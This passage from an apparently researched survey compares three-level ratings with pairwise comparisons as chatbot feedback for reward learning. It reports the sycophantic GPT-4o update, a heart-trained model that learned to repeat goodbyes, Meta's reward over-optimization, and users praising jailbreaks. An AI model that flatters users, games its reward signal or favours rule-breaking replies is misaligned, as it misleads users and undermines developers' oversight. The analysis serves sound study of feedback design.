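κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the possible spread in answer quality grows relative to the noise. Doubling the number of replies halves both errors, and doubling the number of answers doubles them. The better format therefore depends on the noise and the spread in quality, but not on how much feedback the developer collects, even though a score can take many values and a comparison only two.

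The limits are too far apart to show exactly when one format becomes better than the other. Even with κ at 0.25, comparisons are certain to give better estimates only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and scores are certain to give better estimates only if they have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) leaves the exact boundary to later work.

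When answers are nearly equal in quality and there are many replies, a direct calculation puts the error of comparisons at about 0.79 × σ_o² × d/n. Comparisons then have a smaller error than scores unless their noise is more than 13 percent larger. If people compared two answers by privately scoring both, the noise would be 41 percent larger and scores would have the smaller error. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people judging a difference more accurately than they judge two answers separately.

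Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on questions with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing. A developer shouldn't rely on somebody else's measurements, since even Shah and colleagues' own figures changed within a year. For city distances, they reported an error of 46 percent for scores in 2014 but 20 percent in 2015, while the error for comparisons was 17 percent both times. For advertising taglines, comparisons now do slightly worse than scores, with an error of 44 percent against 42.

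The theorem doesn't apply exactly to chatbot feedback. It covers numeric scores, and three labels would lose some of the scores' precision. It also requires comparisons that link all the answers together, but users compare only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't cover differences in quality between answers to different prompts.

A developer can still follow the advice by measuring bits instead of σ. Suppose a pilot found that a label contained 0.5 bits of information about the known quality of an answer and that 1 percent of users asked for a label gave one, while a comparison contained 0.3 bits and 0.5 percent of users asked made one. With these invented figures, labels would yield 5 bits per thousand users asked and comparisons 1.5. If the model were already so good that nearly every label was "correct", a label might contain only 0.1 bits, and labels would then yield 1 bit per thousand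 users asked, less than comparisons.

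## Experiments that compare or combine the two

When a system trained on graded feedback beats one trained on comparisons, as WildReward did on some tests, the cause may be differences in the data rather than the type of feedback. Researchers can rule this out by having people both grade and compare the same answers, then training the same kind of model on each set of judgments.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared ratings with pairwise comparisons of translations. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English machine translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, from "very bad" to "very good". Fourteen students compared the two translations of each sentence and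 could answer "no preference". A quarter of the material appeared twice, to test whether people repeated their own judgements.

### Effort and agreement

The table shows how far the students agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for complete agreement.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Different students, all replies | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for how each student used the scale | 0.28 | not applicable |
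| After dropping inconsistent students | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| After dropping the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same student, second time | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Before the data was cleaned, agreement between students was low and about the same in both formats. Students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than those who rated them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found the task slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for rating. Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of errors against each other and to grade long sentences with one serious mistake. Students comparing translations had trouble when the two were similar or equally bad.

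*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) quotes the figures 0.51 and 0.39 and concludes that people rate more reliably than they compare. But those figures leave out half of the raters and nearly two thirds of the students who compared. A developer could rarely exclude people this way, because it requires the same person to judge the same answers twice. Adjusting for strictness also requires several ratings from each person.

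White and colleagues' participants, by contrast, found comparing robot clips more demanding than rating them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested effort with people closer to a product's real users. People with paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot, then described how they wanted it to behave by filling in a rating questionnaire, comparing every pair of settings, or commenting freely. On average, the questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds and the comments 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, since five settings make ten pairs, but a chatbot would show users only one pair at a time.

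People may agree more when a label names a specific fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark irrelevant or repetitive passages, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information in one answer to each factual question. The same group also compared four answers to each question, in all six pairs. The workers agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the error types being more concretely defined.

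This supports replacing "partially correct" with labels such as "incomplete" or "contains a mistake". But the workers spent about six minutes per question on either task, and few users would spend that long on an answer they had already read. In that time, the workers either marked errors in one answer or compared four, so marking errors took longer per answer.

### Reward models from matched replies

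In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test at the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five paid annotators judged most pairs of answers. Each annotator first rated both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but not declare a tie.

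The two answers received the same helpfulness rating in about 27 percent of pairs. In 45.5 percent of those ties, or 12 percent of all pairs, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. But in 7 percent of all pairs, the ratings differed and the annotators' choices cancelled out, leaving no overall preference. Comparisons therefore left 22 percent of pairs without a winner, only about five percentage points fewer than ratings did.

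In Wang and colleagues' data, the difference between two answers' ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference, at 0.90. Bansal and colleagues had found much more conflict between ratings and comparisons, but they used different people for each format and had the raters score each answer separately. Wang and colleagues' annotators compared the two answers just after rating both, and may have tried to be consistent.

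Wang and colleagues then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the replies. They tested the models on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices and their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices and their strength | 93.7 |

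Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if training uses all the information the annotators gave. The "choices only" rows are more relevant to a product that asks only which answer is better. Choices alone did worse than ratings alone, and adding choices to a model already trained on ratings didn't improve it. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. The ratings also had five levels and came from several people per answer, so a single user's three-level label would contain less information.

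Whitfill and Slocum also found that training on the strength of people's preferences improved a model's predictions. A model trained on the amounts people said they would pay for an improvement predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained only on their choices.

Kreutzer and colleagues got a better reward model from ratings than from pairwise comparisons. They trained one model to predict ratings and another, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to predict choices. Because 800 human judgements are very few, they also trained both models on automatically scored translations. On new sentences, the rating model's scores correlated at 0.22 with a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 0.13 for the comparison model.

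This gap was larger (0.26 against 0.13) when an automatic score supplied the replies, so human error can't explain it. A more likely reason is that the ratings gave the model 800 targets, one per translation, while the comparisons gave it 400, one per pair.

Wu and colleagues' reward model for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9 percent of the time, while their model for overall preference matched people's choices 57.2 percent of the time. These are different tasks, so the result shows that completeness is easier to predict but doesn't show that it makes a better reward. The completeness model also learned from comparisons, because they converted the error labels into pairs in which one answer was missing less information, then trained the model with the usual pairwise loss.

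### Trained systems

Kreutzer and colleagues used their reward models to improve a translation system. They measured the results with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Ratings used directly as rewards | 27.5 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model from ratings | 28.1 |

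The advantage of ratings over comparisons was statistically significant but small. Training on human translations of TED talks would have added up to 7 points. The table is also relevant to a comparison that Gao and colleagues later called for, between a learned reward model and rewards assigned directly to labels. The reward model did better, probably because it could score any number of new translations, while the direct method could learn only from the 800 that students had rated. The translation system was small and of a type developers no longer use, so the exact gains have little bearing on current models.

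Ratings from real users had worked much less well. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier project in which users of an online shopping site gave 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale to about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on those ratings failed, although it worked with simulated, error-free feedback on the same kind of text. The researchers blamed unreliable ratings and turned to signals from how people used the site's search. The failure shows that even a large number of ratings can be useless for training if users give them carelessly, but not that comparisons would have worked better, because those users made none.

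Wu and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-large, with either their three error-based reward models or the one based on overall preference. Workers then compared the answers to 200 new questions. They preferred the error-trained model's answer on 61 questions (30.5 percent) and the preference-trained model's on 49 (24.5 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. The rest were ties. Training on preferences reduced factual errors but increased the amount of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.

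The error-trained model also received rewards after each sentence or part of a sentence, while the preference-trained model received one at the end of the answer. This difference could explain some of the error-trained model's advantage. Wu and colleagues also had to choose how much each error counted. Doubling the weight on relevance shortened the average answer by about a third and made it less complete.

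The result can also depend on how people evaluate the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each model to choose the best of several answers from Alpaca-7B. People judged the chosen answers against reference answers. When they compared the answers, the system built on comparisons beat the unassisted model by 11.2 percentage points and the system built on ratings beat it by 5.3. When they rated the answers, the gains were 4 points for the system built on comparisons and 5 for the one built on ratings. A developer who evaluates only with side-by-side votes may therefore favour training on comparisons without knowing it. RewardBench, which consists of pairs, could have the same bias.

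In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons. They trained agents on ten control tasks, such as making a robot walk or a car merge into traffic. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, even though the simulation left out the closest pairs, which people find hardest to judge.

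They also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the trained agent performed. Some agents did well with a reward model that correlated poorly with the true reward, and others did badly with one that correlated highly. A one-point lead on a reward-model benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will produce a better chatbot.

### When theory favours comparisons

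Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, tried to explain mathematically why training on comparisons had worked so well in practice. They assume that people distort the true reward when they rate. Better answers still get higher ratings on average, but the gaps between answers' ratings no longer match the gaps in true reward. In their main example, an answer with a true reward of r, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets an average rating of r².

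Two poor answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, so telling them apart would take about 11 times as many ratings with the same amount of noise. With n ratings, the policy's shortfall from the best policy can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4), while n comparisons guarantee a rate of about 1/n^(1/2). At those rates, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings but only 4 times as many comparisons.

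The advantage rests on the assumption that people's ratings are biased and their comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues also worked out what happens if people distort the reward in the same way when comparing. For a choice between two answers, they proved that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25 × σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer replies whenever σ² is 4 or less. The average ratings lie between 0 and 1, so this holds even if the noise has a standard deviation twice as wide as that whole range.

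In the matched experiments by Kreutzer and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, ratings did at least as well as comparisons. Ji and colleagues think people's comparisons are probably less biased than ratings, because systems trained on comparisons, such as InstructGPT, have done well. But that success doesn't show how the same systems would have done with ratings.

They also prove that if the data cover few of the alternatives and noise sometimes produces extreme ratings, a standard cautious algorithm can keep choosing a worse answer no matter how many ratings it gets. Three-level labels avoid extreme values because no reply can be rated below "wrong" or above "correct". However, the theory doesn't cover cases where strict and lenient users ask different questions, because it assumes that the distortion depends only on the answer's true reward.

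### Using both

Wang and colleagues got their best results by training on ratings first and then on comparisons labeled with the strength of the preference. They then raised the reward model's score from 93.7 to 94.1 by moving its weights slightly further in the direction the comparison training had moved them. Using this reward model for reinforcement learning, they raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, the highest at the time. Because their main runs all used the combined reward model, the results don't show how much of this gain came from combining the two kinds of feedback.

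Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and averaged the models' predictions. The models' rewards were on different scales, so they rescaled them before averaging. The average of all six matched the best single kind on one simulated robot, but did no better than the typical single kind on another. In a smaller preliminary test on one robot, combining two kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone, unless one of them was corrections, which had worked worst.

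The order of the two kinds of feedback may matter too. In simulations in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), learning worked best when demonstrations came first, while little was known about the reward, and comparisons then refined the estimate. Three-level ratings contain much less information than demonstrations, but they could similarly provide a rough estimate for comparisons to refine.

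*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends reward models that score one answer at a time when each answer needs its own score, and models that compare answers when the goal is to rank them. A developer could similarly use three-level labels to identify answers that are good or bad overall, and comparisons to distinguish between answers that would get the same label.

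A single reward model can learn from both. It gives each answer a score, which predicts labels through two thresholds and predicts choices through the difference between two scores. Training then minimises

label loss + λ × comparison loss

where λ sets how much the comparisons count. The comparison loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the difference in scores multiplied by a learned constant, because people may be more consistent in one format than in the other.

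Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1.8, and two answers about St Albans both score 3.0. The model predicts that 77 percent of users would mark each one "correct". If three quarters of users prefer the first answer and the constant is 1, the comparisons push the scores apart to about 3.55 and 2.45. The model now predicts that 85 percent of users would mark the first answer "correct" and 66 percent the second. A handful of labels on each answer could not have revealed that difference. The labels keep both scores from drifting up or down together, which the comparison loss alone would allow.

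Wang and colleagues' method, which trains on ratings and then on comparisons, doesn't preserve this fixed scale. Their rating model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, but their final model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. They recommend rating models for filtering data by an absolute score and comparison models for reinforcement learning. A developer could use the rating model to reject poor answers and the comparison model to rank the rest.

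*PaTaRM* (2025) trains a model to score single answers using only comparisons, without any absolute labels. This removes the need to collect ratings, but the comparisons still don't show when both answers are bad.

The combined design also gives developers a reason to show users pairs with equal ratings. If Wang and colleagues' figures held elsewhere, 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would include about 270 with equal ratings, and comparisons would identify a winner in about 120 of those. Showing only pairs with equal ratings would raise that to about 455 winners from 1,000 comparisons. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the reward model has to predict which answers would get the same label, and a single user's vote on such a close pair is less reliable than the combined judgement of several annotators.

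The comparisons that are easiest to collect are also poorly suited to this design. They follow a user's own request for a second answer, so most of them probably involve a bad first answer. A developer with a strong model needs comparisons between two good answers, and getting those would mean interrupting some users who were already satisfied.

### What the studies measured

None of the studies in the table had users give both three-level labels and comparisons for the same chatbot answers. Most measured only one or two of the three criteria: burden, informativeness and suitability for reward learning.

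| Study | Judges and material | Burden | Informativeness | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Students, translations | Perceived difficulty | Agreement | Reward models and policies |
| Wang and colleagues | Paid annotators, chatbot answers | Not measured | Agreement and ties | Reward models |
| Wu and colleagues | Crowdworkers, long answers | Time | Agreement | Reward models and policies |
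| Bansal and colleagues | Crowdworkers and GPT-3.5, chatbot answers | Not measured | Agreement | Choosing the best of several answers |
| Metz and colleagues | Simulated judges, control tasks | Not measured | Effect of added noise | Reward models and policies |
| Ji and colleagues | None (theory) | Not measured | Assumed | Proofs about policies |
| Shah and colleagues | Crowdworkers, seven short tasks | Time | Errors | Not measured |
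| White and colleagues | Non-experts, robot clips | Time and workload | Not measured | Policies |

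## Who gives feedback and what they reward

Most of the judges in these experiments were paid annotators or simulations. When a developer relies on ordinary users instead, careless clicks roughly cancel out in a large enough sample. But if the people who reply differ from those who don't, or if users consistently reward the wrong thing, the error remains and a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in a wrong result.

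### The few who reply

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 users, of whom 700 are satisfied and 300 are not. If 1 percent of the satisfied users and 3 percent of the dissatisfied ones rate the answer, the developer gets 7 favourable ratings and 9 unfavourable ones. From these, the developer would estimate that 56 percent of users are dissatisfied, when the true figure is 30 percent. With a million users at the same rates, the developer would get 7,000 favourable ratings and 9,000 unfavourable ones, and the estimate would still be 56 percent.

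This can stop a reward model from ranking answers correctly because users reply at different rates to different kinds of answer. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users gave its messages, found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example when training their reward model. Hearts are so rare that most of these messages were probably fine, and the reward model partly learned which moments prompt people to react.

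Three-level labels reduce this problem because they distinguish a "wrong" rating from no rating, so the developer can leave out users who didn't reply. Comparisons also reduce it, because the user judges two answers given at the same point in the same conversation. But neither format shows what users who don't reply think, and people willing to read two answers may be even less typical than those who press a button. To estimate the resulting error, a developer could pay a random sample of users to reply and compare their judgements with those of users who reply unpaid.

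The people who give feedback can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Such conversations became more common in the thumbs data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the model had changed, users trusted it more, or different users had started giving feedback.

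### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
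|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to exploit this, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

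Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

The study didn't test three-level labels or comparisons, but either might have prevented this failure. "Correct" is an odd label for a farewell, and in a comparison, a user who wanted to keep talking would probably choose a useful reply over a goodbye.

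### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward.

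Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one stays the same. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the primary reward is 0.8 for frank criticism and 0.6 for praise, while the thumbs reward is 0.4 for criticism and 0.9 for praise. If the thumbs reward is added with a weight of 0.2, criticism scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.78. With a weight of 0.5, praise scores higher, at 1.05 to 1.00.

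OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI did not publish the side-by-side results separately, but they evidently didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. This isn't surprising, because someone who would give praise a thumbs up may also prefer it to criticism in a comparison. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

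In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users usually give three-level ratings and pairwise comparisons right after reading, so neither format captures how they feel once the consequences are clear.

The thumbs data from Claude suggests that this delay matters. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for the harms Sharma and colleagues studied, even when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. But they rated the conversations lower when there were signs that they had acted on the advice. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

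A "correct" button wouldn't help with false beliefs, because a user who holds one would sincerely press it for an answer that agrees. Comparisons don't reliably help either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a reward model of the kind usually trained on comparisons. It sometimes preferred the response with more potential for harm, even though its training had explicitly aimed at helpful, honest and harmless answers.

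### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model for its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, mainly to increase how many people used the characters and how much they used them.

Trained annotators provided the main reward. They chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta's researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on their choices. The researchers filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the models wouldn't simply score replies on those features. They found that data from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

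Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give it a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the models for these two signals largely matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues judged models of user signals unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning because of four biases. The last column of the table is an inference from how comparisons work, not a finding of the study.

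| Bias | How it arises | Would comparing two replies help? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip an early clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions | Partly, but users may still prefer an immediate answer |
| Ending bias | Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common | Yes, because both replies come at the same point, though users may still choose the more flattering one |
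| Uneven ratios | The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict labels from the use alone | Yes, because both replies are for the same use |
| Confounding context | The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation | Yes, because both replies follow the same conversation |

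Three-level ratings would not remove any of these biases if users still chose when to rate. Asking for ratings at random moments would reduce the first two but interrupt users more often.

An experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that judging one answer at a time is not the main problem. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But these labels came from comparisons, so they lacked the biases that arise when users choose which messages to react to.

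The decision at Meta also followed the failure of version 12. A reward model trained on conversations with real users scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In a test with users, the share of people using the characters rose by only 0.05 percent, and those people used them 2.9 percent less. Version 12 also used far more emojis than before. Meta now tries to keep reward-model win rates below 65 percent.

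Meta calculates these win rates with reward models trained on preferences, so Version 12's failure shows that a developer can also over-optimize a reward learned from comparisons. The failure is therefore not clear evidence against thumbs feedback.

After this, Meta used the models for thumbs up and continued conversations only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the chatbot to imitate the best ones. This is safer than reinforcement learning because a flawed model can only choose among existing replies. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot can keep moving towards whatever the flawed model rewards, such as saying goodbye more and more often.

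The annotators were not very consistent either. In one experiment, three of them judged each pair. An untrained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 59.0 percent of the time, and training on a single annotator's choice for each pair raised this only to 60.2 percent. On pairs where all three agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8 to 71.0 percent. Meta's annotators and users were different groups and were asked different things, so Nie and colleagues' results don't show whether comparisons by users would have been good enough.

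### A confident wrong answer

Whether a reply is engaging is a matter of taste, but many questions have a right answer that the user doesn't know. The person who got the answer "Bavaria" from Gao and colleagues' system could check it against the paragraph. Suppose a chatbot user with no paragraph to check asks which German state Ulm is in and is told, "Ulm is in Bavaria, on the Danube between Stuttgart and Munich." Ulm is in Baden-Württemberg, but the user presses "correct" because the second half of the sentence is true and the whole sentence sounds confident.

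If a second answer said "Baden-Württemberg", the user would see that one of them was wrong and might check a map. But both answers usually come from the same model. If it wrongly says "Bavaria" 80 percent of the time and the two answers are independent, both will be wrong in 64 percent of pairs, and they will disagree in only 32 percent.

Even when the answers disagree, the wrong one can win the vote. Suppose a fifth of users know the right answer is "Baden-Württemberg", and 70 percent of the rest pick "Bavaria" because it sounds more confident. "Baden-Württemberg" then gets only 44 percent of the votes, and training rewards the wrong answer. With three-level labels, users who don't know might press "correct" for whichever answer they see. All users would then mark "Baden-Württemberg" correct, but only 80 percent would mark "Bavaria" correct, so the right answer would score higher. That advantage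 could disappear if users marked the less confident answer "partially correct". A "can't tell" button would help with both formats if users were willing to press it.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps training on people's reactions. Small language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted tasks each day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read a simulated user's reaction and could approve the attempt, reject it or call the reaction unclear. Kongsilp left out a middle score so that the small models would learn only from clear verdicts.

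In an online shop, the simulated customers knew whether the model had bought the right product, but some were polite about failures. One thanked the model warmly for trying and left without a purchase, and the judge counted this as a success. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by training on the true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90 percent of the examples they learned from were still successes. They had few examples to learn from, but the cause of the decline is unknown.

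Rating buttons would remove the need to interpret polite messages, although some polite people might still avoid pressing "wrong". Buttons would not have helped in the second set of tasks, where simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see the database to check whether the agent had made those changes. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but the agent had failed in 80 percent of the conversations the judge accepted.

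Over 30 days of training on feedback, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23 to 4 percent. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13 percent, so feedback may not have caused the whole drop. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent was not statistically significant. Before any training, the judge found approval after 30 percent of failed airline tasks but only 6 percent of successful ones. Some of those tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, which may explain why successes drew less approval.

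Users can't give information they don't have, whether they rate a response on three levels or compare two responses. Kongsilp recommends learning from users' judgments only where the users can check the result. For example, a developer could trust a user's rating of code that the user has run, but use other checks for legal advice.

### What a complaint adds

Users who do know what is wrong can tell a model something it wouldn't have found itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested this by inserting one error into each of 2,000 answers to difficult questions and having two models revise the answers with or without feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the error. The sample is smaller for the two vaguer kinds of feedback.

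| Feedback given | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Pressing "wrong" is equivalent to the second row, which helped, but most of the benefit came from the explanation. Neither three-level labels nor comparisons include one. A developer could let users who press "wrong" or "partially correct" add a short comment. But the complaints in this test were always accurate, because the model that inserted the errors also wrote the feedback. Real users would sometimes complain about things that were right.

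The researchers also studied complaints in real conversations. In an automatic check, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one, but the check agreed only weakly with human checkers. Another model classified only 47.9 percent of the complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Others were personal, such as one from a user who wanted a pasta recipe to be vegan. Pooling labels or votes from many users would mix such tastes with real errors.

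Liu and colleagues had been more doubtful about feedback in conversations. They had GPT-4o mini find praise and complaints in two public collections of chats, then used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. Vicuna scored 6.09 on MT-Bench before training and 6.09 or 6.15 afterwards, depending on the collection. On the harder WildBench, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3. Mistral improved on most tests. But both models did better when they learned from GPT-4o mini's own answers to randomly chosen prompts, which required no feedback.

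Some of the noise came from errors in identifying the feedback, not from the users. When GPT-4o mini labelled every message in a conversation as praise, complaint or neither, it was right only 55.4 percent of the time. Having users choose one of three buttons would avoid these errors. A language model also scored the results, and the study with inserted errors shows how unreliable such judges can be. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model choosing between the two revisions picked that one just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

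### Hostile users

Some users reward a model for breaking its rules. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the Chatbot Arena collection, many of these prompts were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), and the praise encouraged the model to continue. Han and colleagues' reward model also penalised some justified refusals. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on the separate safety reward. Unsafe replies in their safety test still rose from 11.4 percent to 12.8 percent with the lower weight on hearts and to 12.7 percent with the higher one.

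Three-level labels don't stop a hostile user from pressing "wrong" on every refusal. Pairwise comparisons offer some protection, because a vote between two safe answers can't reward a harmful one. But if one of the answers is harmful, the user can vote for it. A developer can limit how much feedback each account contributes in either format, but that won't stop someone with many accounts.
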